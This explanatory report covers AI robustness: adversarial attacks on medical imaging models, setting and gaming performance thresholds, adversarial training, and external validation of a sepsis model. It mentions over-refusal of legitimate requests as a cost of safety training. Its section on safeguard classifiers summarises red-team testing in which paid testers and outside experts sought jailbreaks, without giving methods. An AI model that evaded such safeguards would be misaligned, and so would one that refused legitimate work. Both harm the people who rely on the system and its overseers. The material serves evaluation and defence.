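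Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, trained a model on tissue slides from 897 patients to distinguish three types of kidney cancer. On slides from 249 patients in Aachen, its AUC was 0.960. When the researchers altered these images using full knowledge of the model, the AUC fell to 0.919, 0.749 and 0.429 at three increasing attack strengths. The last score is worse than guessing. People began to notice the changes only at more than 100 times the strength of the strongest of these attacks. On the same task and images, a vision transformer, which is a different type of model, started at 0.958 and fell only to 0.827 under the strongest attack.

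In *Deep Learning for Automated Classification of Tuberculosis-Related Chest X-Ray*, Sathitratanacheewin and Pongpirul (2018) trained a model on X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen, China, and tested it on a different population. Its AUC was 0.85 on other images from that hospital and 0.71 on 112,120 images from a clinical centre in the United States.

The fall from 0.85 to 0.71 is hard to interpret because the task changed along with the population. The Shenzhen images were labelled for tuberculosis, but an "abnormal" American image could show any of fourteen chest conditions. A model that correctly found no tuberculosis in an image of a hernia would have been marked wrong. The Shenzhen test set also had only about 66 images, so the 0.85 could be off by nearly 0.1 in either direction. A sound requirement would keep the definition of a positive case fixed and change only the population.

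Tamponi and colleagues conclude from the comparison that small differences in context lead to very different assessments. But the comparison does not show that context caused the difference, because each team tested what it wanted to study. The kidney model did well on slides from a new hospital and then failed under changes that nobody could see, which shows the risk of choosing only one kind of test. A provider should therefore have to justify leaving any plausible perturbation out of its tests.

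### A rule for the threshold

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, propose a way to get from "appropriate" to a number. Their framework consists of 43 automatic checks for AI systems that generate text, and the check on robustness uses this rule:

threshold = the larger of (floor) and (baseline − tolerance)

The baseline is the performance the provider claims in its technical documentation. The tolerance is the largest loss the provider will accept. The floor is a minimum for the field, taken from a published benchmark or, once one exists, a harmonised standard. Paul and Nandy apply the rule to the share of attacks that a language model withstands, but it works for any rate.

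Suppose the developers of the X-ray system have an improved version that finds 94% of tuberculosis cases on hospital images. They declare 0.94 as the baseline and accept a loss of 0.03 on portable machines. Since 0.94 − 0.03 = 0.91 is above the floor of 0.90, the threshold is 0.91. At that threshold, the system may miss up to 18 of the 200 people with tuberculosis whom the clinics see each year, compared with 12 at the baseline. For the older version, with its baseline of 0.90, the subtraction gives 0.87, so the floor of 0.90 would apply. Its sensitivity of 75% on portable images would be far below that floor.

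The floor of 0.90 has a real counterpart. The World Health Organization (WHO) publishes minimum and optimal characteristics for new tests to guide manufacturers. WHO's *Target product profiles for tuberculosis screening tests* (2025) sets different minimums for three uses:

| Use of the screening test | Minimum sensitivity | Minimum specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Only screening test before diagnosis | 90% | 80% |
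| One of two successive screening tests | 90% | 60% |
| Only screening test, for people whom existing services do not reach | 60% | 98% |

The clinics send flagged patients straight to a laboratory test, so the first row applies. With a specificity baseline of 0.90, the same tolerance of 0.03 and a floor of 0.80, the specificity threshold is 0.87.

WHO based these figures on a model of the whole screening procedure. In general, screening and diagnosis together had to find at least 60% of cases, and about 5% of the people sent for diagnosis had to have tuberculosis. A group of outside experts then voted on the draft, with consensus defined as 80% agreement, and the public could comment.

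### Who chooses the numbers, and how to game them

Under Paul and Nandy's rule, the provider declares all three inputs and records a source for each, so that an assessor can challenge them. The rule still relies on the provider's judgement but makes it visible. That visibility is easily lost, even in their own case study, where they report that an advisory chatbot missed its threshold under attack but do not publish the threshold or the numbers behind it.

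Outside bodies usually set the minimum performance, but the provider chooses which minimum to use. WHO's earlier profile required more than 90% sensitivity and more than 70% specificity, according to *Evaluation of C-Reactive Protein and Computer-Aided Analysis of Chest X-rays*. In that study, CAD4TB reached 68.2% specificity at 90% sensitivity, just short of the old minimum. Under the 2025 profiles, the same result is far too low for a test used alone but good enough for one of two tests. A provider could therefore turn a failure into a pass by rewriting the intended use, so an assessor has to check that clinics actually carry out a second test.

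Meeting WHO's general goal of finding 60% of all cases would be a poor reason to accept the loss on portable machines, because the clinics already know that a better result is possible with hospital images. A provider could also cite that goal to argue that the floor is too strict, since WHO calls its criteria indicative rather than absolute. In WHO's illustration, diagnosis confirms about eight of every nine true cases that the screening test flags, so at 75% sensitivity the clinics would still find two-thirds of all cases.

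The tolerance is the easiest number to manipulate because it has no outside source. The damage is limited in the X-ray example because any tolerance above 0.04 leaves the threshold at the floor, only one percentage point lower than before. In a field without a published floor, a generous tolerance can allow almost any loss. The best defence is to express the tolerance as harm. A tolerance of 0.03 means six more missed cases a year, and the health service can decide whether to accept them or pay for further training on portable images.

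Providers can also understate the baseline. Declaring a baseline of 0.92 instead of 0.94 would lower the threshold to the floor. Competition discourages this, because buyers compare products by the declared accuracy in the instructions for use.

A less obvious problem is that performance can decline gradually as the provider updates the model. If a second version with a sensitivity of 0.91 passes and its result becomes the new baseline, a third version only has to reach the floor of 0.90. Without that floor, it could pass with 0.88, and a fourth could then pass with 0.85. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, call this decline "bio-creep", a term from drug trials. In one of their simulations, each update made one measure 2.5 percentage points worse and the other 1.25 points better, alternating between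 sensitivity and specificity. When each version was compared only with the latest approved one, with a tolerance of 5 points, both measures ended up significantly worse than at the start.

Comparing every update with the first version prevents this decline but can let bad updates through once the models have improved. In a second simulation, the models improved for a while and then fluctuated. By then the first version was so easy to match that this policy approved bad updates almost as readily as a policy that approved everything. Feng and colleagues recommend comparing each update with all previously approved versions and limiting the expected number of wrong approvals over a set period. This worked in their simulations without blocking many useful updates, although they designed it for a patient population that does not change.

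### How many cases the claim needs

Paul and Nandy's check compares the measured rate directly with the threshold, without allowing for chance. Suppose the X-ray system's true sensitivity on portable images is only 90%, and the developers test it on 170 people with tuberculosis. There would still be more than a one-in-three chance that the measured sensitivity reached 91%.

*Diagnostic Accuracy of Tuberculosis Screening Tests in a Prospective Multinational Cohort* reports that CAD4TB had a specificity of 70.3% at a sensitivity of 90%, compared with 68.2% in the study from Lesotho and South Africa. The two figures fall on either side of WHO's old minimum of 70%, but each is uncertain by almost 3 points, so neither study shows whether CAD4TB met it.

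A stricter requirement is that the lower confidence bound, and not just the measured rate, must reach the threshold. A one-sided 95% lower bound is a value calculated from the test results by a method that overshoots the true rate in at most 5% of tests. For a measured rate *p* in *n* cases, the usual approximation based on the normal distribution is:

lower bound = *p* − 1.645 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

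With *p* = 0.94 and a required bound of 0.91, this gives *n* = (1.645/0.03)² × 0.94 × 0.06, or about 170 cases. The system would find 160 of them and miss 10.

The approximation sets the lower bound too high when the rate is close to 100%. The exact binomial bound for 160 out of 170 is 90.2%, so this result would not show that the system meets the 91% threshold. A system with a true sensitivity of exactly 91% would pass the approximate test about 9% of the time instead of the intended 5%. With the exact method, the developers need about 266 cases to support the claim if the measured sensitivity is 94%.

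Even with 266 cases, a good system has a high risk of failing, because a model with a true sensitivity of 94% will score below 94% in roughly half of all tests. The table uses the exact method and assumes that 2% of the people screened have tuberculosis, as in the clinics.

| Confirmed cases in the test | Misses allowed | Chance of passing if true sensitivity is 94% | People to screen |
|---|---|---|---|
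| 170 | 8 | 30% | 8,500 |
| 266 | 16 | 57% | 13,300 |
| 500 | 34 | 80% | 25,000 |

Everyone in the test needs a laboratory result, including people the system clears, because otherwise missed cases would go undetected. It would take the clinics two and a half years to find 500 cases. Developers can find cases faster by recruiting people with symptoms. The multinational study tested 1,392 adults who had coughed for at least two weeks and confirmed tuberculosis in 303 of them (22%). But according to WHO, about half of the people found to have tuberculosis in community surveys report no symptoms. If their X-rays are harder to read, a sensitivity measured on coughing patients will be too high for general screening. The requirement therefore has to specify who counts as a test patient.

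These numbers apply to each claim separately. If the clinics use three types of portable machine and the developers promise 91% on each, they need enough cases for each type. They must also fix the number of attempts in advance. A model just below the threshold has up to a 5% chance of passing one test by luck, but up to about 40% if the developers repeat the test ten times with new patients and report the best result.

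For rare failures, the requirement can be that none occur in a set number of trials. Suppose the developers claim that the software files a score under the wrong patient's name less than once in 1,000 images. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no error in *n* images would be 0.999 to the power of *n*, which falls below 5% at 2,995 images. About 3,000 error-free images therefore support the claim with 95% confidence. Drug researchers use the same calculation for side effects that did not occur in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that they call it the "rule of 3" because the upper limit on the rate is 3 divided by the number of patients. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* extends the rule to other confidence levels. For 99% confidence, the developers would need about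 4,600 images. If they plan to allow a single error, they need about 4,740 for 95% confidence. Even a rate just under 1 in 1,000 would mean up to ten misfiled scores a year in the clinics.

The calculation assumes independent trials that resemble real use. This is a particular problem for language models and agents, because results from 3,000 runs of one prompt reveal almost nothing about how the system handles others. Outputs also vary from run to run, so Bisconti and Galisai (2026) argue in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* that reproducibility should mean stable measured properties rather than identical outputs. They suggest that laboratories report how much results vary between runs and between hardware set-ups. Repeating a fixed set of questions can reveal changes over time. In Paul and Nandy's case study, the chatbot's rate of invented answers on 500 fixed questions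 rose from 3.2% to 7.1% in six weeks, after its operators had rebuilt its document collection three times. The model had not changed, so a requirement for such a system should list new documents among the perturbations.

### General or sector-specific standards

Providers would have less room to game these numbers if a standard set them. Standards experts disagree about how much a standard for all sectors can specify. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's research service, advises the standards bodies to put the core requirements into a small number of general standards. Its *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (2024) allows for sector-specific additions where necessary. It notes that standards may be unable to prescribe metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system, and says general standards should instead tell providers how to choose suitable ones and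 justify their choice. The JRC also warns that too many requirements would be counterproductive, and reports that disputes over new projects had already delayed the work.

Tamponi and colleagues doubt that a standard can be general and still give a provider clear instructions. They point out that the Commission's request allows specifications for particular sectors and asks for at least a range of technical options, with guidance on when to use each. They propose keeping a general layer for principles and terms and adding standards for each sector, each with a list of relevant perturbations. Because such lists go out of date, the standards bodies would also maintain a collection of recommended methods that providers could contribute to.

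The two positions overlap, since both accept a general layer and some sector-specific detail. Bisconti and Galisai describe an arrangement in which a general standard would define families of tests, such as tests on unfamiliar inputs, and a sector profile would add the thresholds. A profile for clinical triage could set a minimum sensitivity and specificity for a given range of disease prevalence, while a rail profile could use the same tests with other limits. They also warn that the sector authority and the digital technology authority may each assume that the other is checking a given safeguard.

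WHO's profiles show that experts can agree on thresholds, but that doing so takes a lot of work. The expert group discussed a first draft in September 2023, and WHO (2025) announced the final version almost two years later, even though the profiles covered a single disease and built on an earlier edition. The profiles specify the temperatures at which a test must work, but not how much accuracy it may lose between one X-ray machine and another, so that tolerance is still up to the provider, even in this well-studied field.

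The statistical part of the problem is the same in every sector, so a general standard could already require providers to declare the baseline and tolerance before testing, to compare updates with all earlier versions, and to use a lower confidence bound. Setting the floor requires knowledge of the field, and many fields have no counterpart to WHO. No comparable body has decided, for instance, how many qualified applicants a recruitment system may reject because their CVs have an unusual layout. Until someone does, the threshold for such a system is the baseline minus the tolerance, both of which the provider chooses.

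## Training a model to withstand changed inputs

The older version of the X-ray model finds 75% of tuberculosis cases on portable machines, below its threshold of 90%. To close that gap, the developers have to train the model differently.

Ordinary training changes the model's adjustable numbers, its parameters, to lower the average loss over the training images. The loss for an image is a number that is large when the model's output is far from the correct answer. An average over 60,000 hospital X-rays doesn't measure how well the model handles images from portable machines. Developers can change the training images or replace the average with a stricter target.

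### Broader data and augmentation

The most direct remedy is to add X-rays from the portable machines to the training set. This is slow, because the clinics see only about 200 people with tuberculosis a year. Augmentation is cheaper. Each time the software loads a training image, it makes a random change and keeps the label. To imitate the low contrast of a portable machine, it can move every pixel towards the image's average brightness *m*:

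new pixel = *m* + *c* × (old pixel − *m*)

With *c* = 0.8, the image loses 20% of its contrast. If the software picks a new *c* between 0.6 and 1 each time, the model trains on the same lungs at many contrasts, and features that disappear at low contrast become less useful for lowering the loss.

*RobustBench*, a public comparison of robust image classifiers by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, includes results for augmentation on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The models were also tested on copies of the photographs with blur, noise, fog and similar damage. An ordinary model classified 76.72% of the clean images and 39.48% of the damaged ones correctly. A model of the same architecture, trained with an augmentation method called AugMix, reached 77.34% and 49.33%, a gain of about ten percentage points on damaged images with no loss of accuracy on clean ones.

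Changes to a training image must leave its label correct. Strong blur can erase a small lesion, and the model would then learn to flag images that show no sign of disease. The changes can also imitate real images poorly. Portable machines may add noise or distort the edges of the image as well as reduce contrast, so the developers still need images from real portable machines to test the model.

Adding more data of the same kind makes a model only slightly more robust. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 vision models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Ten times as much data reduced the success rate of attacks by 3.2% on average, while a model ten times as large reduced it by 13.4%. Some models trained on carefully selected images did better than others trained on far larger but less selective collections.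 The study measured attacks, so it is only indirect evidence about X-ray machines, but a few thousand images from portable machines would probably help the clinics more than another 100,000 from city hospitals.

### Training for the worst-off group

Suppose the developers obtain 3,000 portable X-rays, 300 of them from people with tuberculosis. Those 300 make up less than 0.5% of the new training set of 63,000, so they hardly affect the average loss. Model A might have a loss of 0.80 on these 300 images and 0.25 on all others, while model B has 0.40 and 0.28. By the standard of ordinary training, A is better because its average loss is 0.253 compared with 0.281 for B, even though B is much better for the patients whom the clinics are missing.

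Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) replaces the average with the loss of the worst-off group. It looks for the model *f* that solves

min<sub>*f*</sub> max<sub>*λ*</sub> Σ<sub>*g*</sub> *λ*<sub>*g*</sub> *L*<sub>*g*</sub>(*f*)

where *L*<sub>*g*</sub> is the average loss in group *g*, and the weights *λ*<sub>*g*</sub> are not negative and add up to 1. The maximum always puts the whole weight on the group with the highest loss, so B wins with 0.40 against 0.80. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) applies the method to clinical data, with one group for each combination of tests that doctors ordered. The size of such a group reflects past habits of ordering tests, which can change, so it is a poor measure of how much the group should count.

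The software keeps a weight for each group. After each batch of images, it raises the weights of the groups with high losses, lowers the others, and adjusts the model to reduce the weighted loss. Once the group with the highest loss has improved enough, the weight shifts to another.

The result depends on how the developers define the groups. If they group only by machine, the 2,700 healthy portable images will outweigh the 300 sick ones, so they should group by both machine and diagnosis. *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026) notes that these labels are needed only for training, so the clinics' software does not have to identify which machine took an image.

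Small groups cause a different problem, because a large network can memorise 300 images and bring the loss in every group close to zero. The group weights then have nothing left to correct, even if the model still fails on new patients. Developers can make memorising harder by stopping training early or adding a penalty for large parameters. If a group's loss is high because its images are unreadable, training concentrates on images that no model could classify and neglects the rest. The method also protects performance only on mixtures of the groups in the training data. If the clinics buy a new type of machine, its images may belong to none of those groups.

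### The worst case within a budget

Adversarial training applies the same idea to individual images. It replaces each image with the worst version allowed by a stated limit, called the perturbation budget.

A model with two features can illustrate the effect of a small change to the input. The model multiplies the first feature by 3 and the second by −2, then adds the results to get a score. A positive score means the model predicts tuberculosis, which is the correct diagnosis in this example. For the input (1, 0.5), the score is 3 × 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 2. The margin, which is how far the score is from zero on the correct side, is therefore also 2.

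Now let each feature change by up to 0.2. The worst change lowers the first feature to 0.8 and raises the second to 0.7, which cuts the margin to 2.4 − 1.4 = 1.0. With a budget of 0.5, the worst input is (0.5, 1), the margin is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, and the answer flips. In general, for a budget of *ε* per feature:

worst-case margin = margin − *ε* × (sum of the weights' absolute values)

In the example this is 2 − 5*ε*, so the answer can flip as soon as the budget exceeds 0.4.

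An X-ray image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has a million features. Even if each feature's weight had an absolute value of only 0.001, these values would add up to 1,000. Changing each pixel by 0.002, on a scale from 0 to 1, could then move the score by 2, although nobody would see the change.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its standard form:

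min<sub>*θ*</sub> E<sub>(*x*, *y*)</sub> [ max<sub>*δ* ∈ *Δ*</sub> *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ]

Here *θ* stands for the parameters, *x* for an image, *y* for its correct label, *δ* for a change, *Δ* for all the changes within the budget and E for the average over the data. In each round, the software takes a batch of images and, for each one, searches for the change that raises the loss *L* most. It then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the changed images.

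For the model with two features, the formula above gives the worst change exactly. For a neural network, the software can only approximate it by raising the loss in small steps. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps per image in their main experiment, which makes each round take roughly eight times as much computation as in ordinary training. When they repeated the search from 100,000 random starting points on the same image, it kept ending at similar losses. This suggests that the search rarely misses a much worse change, but does not prove it. They also found that adversarial training needs large networks, because small ones ended up giving the same answer for every image.

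The experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and allowed attacks to change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. An ordinary network classified 95.2% of the clean images correctly. The adversarially trained network reached 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under the strongest attack in the main tests.

Later models have improved on both figures. The table gives results from RobustBench, which tests all models with the same set of attacks and lowers a model's score if a more specialised attack succeeds more often. TRADES is a 2019 training method with an adjustable balance between accuracy and robustness, and MixedNUTS combines an ordinary network with a robust one. The CIFAR-10 leader comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), and the ImageNet leader uses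 a method called MIMIR.

| Dataset and budget | Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TRADES | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MixedNUTS | 95.19% | 69.71% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Bartoldson and colleagues (leader) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
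| ImageNet, 4/255 | Ordinary training | 76.52% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | MIMIR (leader) | 78.62% | 59.68% |

Bartoldson and colleagues trained their model on an additional 300 million synthetic images. Few makers of medical devices could do the same, because nobody can confirm a synthetic patient's diagnosis with a laboratory test.

The leaderboard's newest entries date from 2024, so it no longer shows the best published result. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (2026) describes a network that filters images before classifying them and beats the previous best by 0.6 points on the standard set of attacks. Results for such filters call for caution because a defence can hinder a particular attack without making the model more robust. MeanSparse also adds a component to a trained network, and its score fell from 75.28% to 73.10% when testers used an attack adapted to it.

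Robustness within the budget is also a poor predictor of robustness to changes outside it. Croce and colleagues tested an ordinary model and three adversarially trained ones on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy fog. The ordinary model got 74.4% right and the other three between 22.0% and 38.8%. Adversarial training does help on average across all kinds of damage, but fog mainly reduces contrast, which is also the problem with the portable X-ray machines. Adversarial training could therefore make things worse for the clinics, and contrast augmentation is the better place to start.

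### Whether robustness costs accuracy

Adversarial training made Mądry and colleagues' network about 8 percentage points less accurate on unaltered inputs. Researchers disagree about whether such a loss is unavoidable or a weakness of current methods.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves that a trade-off between robustness and accuracy is unavoidable in at least one case. In the paper's invented task, one strong feature, whose value is either 1 or −1, points to the correct class 95% of the time. Many weak features each lean only slightly towards the correct class, but with 10,000 of them and a lean of 0.03 each, their average is right more than 99% of the time. Changing each feature by 0.06 can make all the weak features lean the other way, but it hardly affects the strong one.

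An accurate model therefore has to use the weak features, which a robust model has to ignore. If a model's clean accuracy is 1 − *δ*, its accuracy under attack is at most 19*δ*, so a model with 99% clean accuracy gets at most 19% under attack. A model that uses only the strong feature gets 95% accuracy with or without an attack. Unlimited data would not help, because the conflict lies in the task itself. However, Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training can raise clean accuracy when there are few training images, because it works like data augmentation.

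In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), Hongyang Zhang and colleagues divided the error under attack into two parts. The natural error is the share of images that the model gets wrong without any change. The boundary error is the share that it gets right unchanged but wrong after a change within the budget. For the CIFAR-10 leader, these are 6.3% and 20.0%, for a total of 26.3%. Their training method, TRADES, has a loss term for each part, and developers choose how much weight to give the second. In the table, the TRADES model is 9 points more accurate under attack than the model of Mądry and colleagues and 2 points less accurate on clean images. The division helps developers manage a trade-off, but it does not show that one must exist, since both errors could be zero.

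Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argued that a model can be both accurate and robust on ordinary photographs. They measured the distance between images of different classes as the largest difference in any colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. In CIFAR-10, the smallest distance between two training images of different classes was 0.21, while the usual limit on how much an attacker may change any value is 0.03. If two classes are more than twice the limit apart, a change within the limit cannot bring an image closer to the wrong class than to its own. A model that picks the nearest class would then be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Yang and colleagues so attributed the trade-off seen in practice to the training methods, which they found generalise poorly to new images. Adding dropout, which switches off random parts of the network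 during training, improved accuracy on both unchanged and altered images for some methods.

Their proof shows that a good model exists but not that anyone can find it with a realistic amount of data. The nearest-class model would need every possible image of each class. Also, a large difference in a single pixel is enough to make two images far apart by the distance they use, so almost any two photographs are far apart, even if a learner would find them hard to tell apart.

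It is still unclear whether medical images behave like these photographs. Some people with laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis have nearly normal X-rays. If faint patterns in the lung tissue are the only sign of their disease, the task is closer to the one Tsipras and colleagues invented, and a robust model would inevitably miss some of those cases.

Newer theory supports both sides. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) cites Preetum Nakkiran's proposal that accuracy falls because the models are too simple for robust classification. This fits the experiments by Mądry and colleagues, in which small networks failed. But *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that, for one simplified type of model and data, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy even with unlimited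 data.

In practice, robust models are still less accurate on clean images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the 186 robust models on RobustBench with ordinary ones. Where an ordinary model with the same architecture was available, the robust models scored 4 to 14 points lower on average, depending on the dataset and budget. The gap depends heavily on which ordinary model is used for comparison. The CIFAR-10 leader is only 1.1 points below the ordinary model in the table, but 5.8 points below the best one Bunzel found. On ImageNet, the leader seems more accurate than the ordinary model in the table because that model is an older, smaller network. The best ordinary model reaches 91%, more than 12 points above the leader.

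Better methods have reduced, but not eliminated, the accuracy that models lose on clean (unaltered) inputs when they are trained to withstand attacks. On CIFAR-10, the average clean accuracy of new robust models rose from 87.0% in 2019 to 91.4% in 2024. *Robust Alignment* (2026) reports gains over earlier adversarial training, not over ordinary training, in both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) tested two networks that recognise places from photographs. Standard adversarial training lowered their clean performance by 9.5 and 6.9 points after three passes through the data, while a new method lowered it by 2.2 and 1.4 points. When the loss was limited to 5 points, only the new method produced a robust model. Standard adversarial training eventually produced more robust models, but they lost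 about three times as much clean performance.

The developers of the X-ray system should therefore measure how much accuracy adversarial training loses on their own data and weigh that loss against the threat of tampering. Suppose it lowered the improved model's sensitivity on hospital images from 94% to 90%. The clinics would miss eight more people a year, and the model would already be below its 91% threshold without any images from portable machines. That loss would not be worthwhile for clinics whose patients want a correct diagnosis, but an immigration authority whose applicants have a motive to tamper with images might accept it.

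### Safety training for language models

Developers also have to train language models to refuse some requests. Once a model has learned to predict text, they train it further on example requests with the answers they want. People or other models then compare pairs of answers, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. In safety training, the examples include harmful requests, which the model should refuse, and harmless requests on similar subjects, which it should answer helpfully. Without the harmless examples, the model would also learn to refuse legitimate requests, such as a pharmacist's question about overdoses.

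Testers then look for harmful requests that the model still answers, and developers add these to the next round of training. This resembles adversarial training, with testers doing the search. The main difference is that no formula defines the budget of permitted changes. A limit of "up to 8 per colour value" covers every permitted change to an image, but nobody can list all the wordings that preserve a sentence's meaning, so developers can train only on the examples they have found or generated.

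Safety training changes the same parameters that the model uses for everything else. Developers who want slightly fewer refusals on one subject may have to retrain the model and check that nothing else has changed. This is one reason to add a separate classifier, whose threshold they can adjust within minutes.

### Safeguard classifiers and what they cost

An input classifier reads the user's request before the language model answers. An output classifier reads the answer as the model produces it and can stop it partway. Each classifier scores how likely the text is to be harmful, and the system blocks the exchange if the score is above a threshold. A lower threshold blocks more harmful text but also more harmless text, so developers face the same trade-off between sensitivity and specificity as in the X-ray system.

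*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), from the AI company Anthropic, reports results for such a pair of classifiers. The developers wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and used it to generate training examples. On 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the share of refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. They increased the computation needed to run the language model by 23.7%.

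*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the next versions of Anthropic's classifiers, which block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An "exchange classifier" replaces the earlier pair of classifiers and assesses the answer together with the request, because an answer can look harmless when read without the question.

To measure protection, paid testers looked for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. A weakness counted as high-risk if it drew answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Testers found 13 high-risk weaknesses in 695,000 queries against the older pair and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, which is less than half the rate. These counts are too small to show which system is stronger. If the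 two were equally weak and every query had the same chance of success, a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would still occur about a quarter of the time.

The exchange classifier needed 50% more computation than the older pair, so Cunningham and colleagues put a lighter classifier in front of it, which reads all traffic and passes on about 10%. The lighter classifier can raise many false alarms because they lead only to a second check, not to a refusal. Together with newer models and more efficient software, this reduced computation by a factor of 5.4. Testers found five high-risk weaknesses in 569,000 queries, almost the same rate as for the exchange classifier alone.

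The final version uses a linear probe for the first check. Like the model with two features above, the probe is a weighted sum, but its inputs are numbers that the language model has already calculated while writing its answer, so it needs almost no extra computation. During training, the developers average the probe's score over several neighbouring words or word fragments so that one odd word cannot make a whole answer look harmful. The second check combines a probe with a separate classifier.

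This version flagged 0.05% of live traffic in a trial and used less than a fortieth as much computation as the exchange classifier. If the older pair still used about 23.7% as much computation as the language model, the new system adds roughly 1%. Some of the flagged exchanges may have been harmful, so refused harmless requests made up at most 0.05% of traffic.

In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a jailbreak that made the final version answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unguarded model. The paid testers also found none for the two-stage version without probes, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. A failed search is therefore weak evidence of robustness if more skilled people have not yet tried. These figures do not measure the share of all harmful answers that the classifiers block, because the testers chose their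 queries to break the system and real attackers would choose others.

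## Testing and proving robustness before release

After the developers retrain the X-ray model on low-contrast images and on X-rays from portable machines, they have to show that the new version is robust enough to release. ISO/IEC (2021) sorts the methods into three families. Statistical methods measure performance on a sample of inputs, empirical methods rely on trials and expert judgement, and formal methods prove a statement about every input in a defined set.

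In the introduction to their July 2023 standard on formal methods, ISO/IEC note that statistical analysis can demonstrate robustness, but that proving it takes some form of formal analysis. In June 2026, they still listed the companion standard on statistical methods as a draft.

### Altered images and matched pairs

In the simplest statistical test, the developers deliberately degrade the test images. They reduce the contrast to 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of the original and record sensitivity and specificity at each step. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) built the best-known collection of degraded photographs, with 15 types of damage, such as blur, snow and compression, at five strengths each. Testing at several strengths shows where performance drops. If the X-ray model works at 80% contrast but fails at 70%, the developers know to measure the contrast of images from the clinics' machines.

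The draft standard requires testers to examine each perturbation separately where possible, and then in meaningful combinations. Ten perturbations make 45 pairs, so the developers have to choose the pairs that occur together. Low contrast and blur are a good pair to test, because weak portable machines need longer exposures, which give patients more time to move.

Artificial damage is only as realistic as the formula used to create it, so the developers also need real images. ISO/IEC distinguish two ways of collecting them. In the first, each normal image is paired with one that differs only in the condition under study, such as an X-ray of the same patient taken on a portable machine an hour later. If the model flags one and clears the other, the change of machine is almost certainly the reason. But such pairs will be scarce, because the second X-ray exposes the patient to more radiation.

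The alternative is to compare two separate sets of patients, one for each condition. The draft then requires the condition under study to be the main difference between the sets. The American test of the Shenzhen tuberculosis model did not meet this requirement, because the definition of a positive case also changed.

A test result also applies only to the version the developers tested. They might later store the model's parameters with 8 bits each instead of 32 so that it runs on a cheap laptop. The draft recommends statistical tests after any such change to check that the model still meets its thresholds.

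### Estimating the probability of rare failures

Random sampling hardly ever finds very rare failures. If random noise makes the model miss a particular patient's tuberculosis once in a million tries, the developers would need several million noisy copies of the image to estimate that rate.

Multi-level splitting, which Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2019) applied to neural networks, needs far fewer copies. The software makes 1,000 noisy copies and keeps the 100 with the lowest scores. It generates new copies similar to those, keeps the lowest-scoring tenth again, and repeats this until the scores fall below the threshold for a flag. If this takes six rounds, the estimated probability is (1/10)⁶, or one in a million, from about 6,000 copies. Real applications need more copies for a stable estimate.

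ISO/IEC include this method in the draft but warn that it is not "sound", meaning that it cannot guarantee the absence of failures. It can miss a failure if the score does not decline gradually towards it. The result also depends on the kind of noise the developers chose and does not apply to deliberate attacks.

### Data from other hospitals: the Epic sepsis model

A model can pass every test at the hospitals that supplied its training data and still fail elsewhere. External validation checks for this by testing the finished model on data from places that had no part in its development.

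The best-known case is a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Epic Systems, an American supplier of patient-record software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays by 27,697 adults at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, about 7%. The model's AUC was only 0.63. At a threshold within the range that Epic recommended, it missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases, so its sensitivity was 33%. It still raised alerts in 18% of all stays, and only about one alert in eight was correct. It flagged a patient with sepsis who had not received antibiotics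 in time in only 183 cases.

The gap is probably due in part to the model's use of antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the model gets credit for detecting what the doctor had noticed. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUCs in external tests other than Michigan's ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

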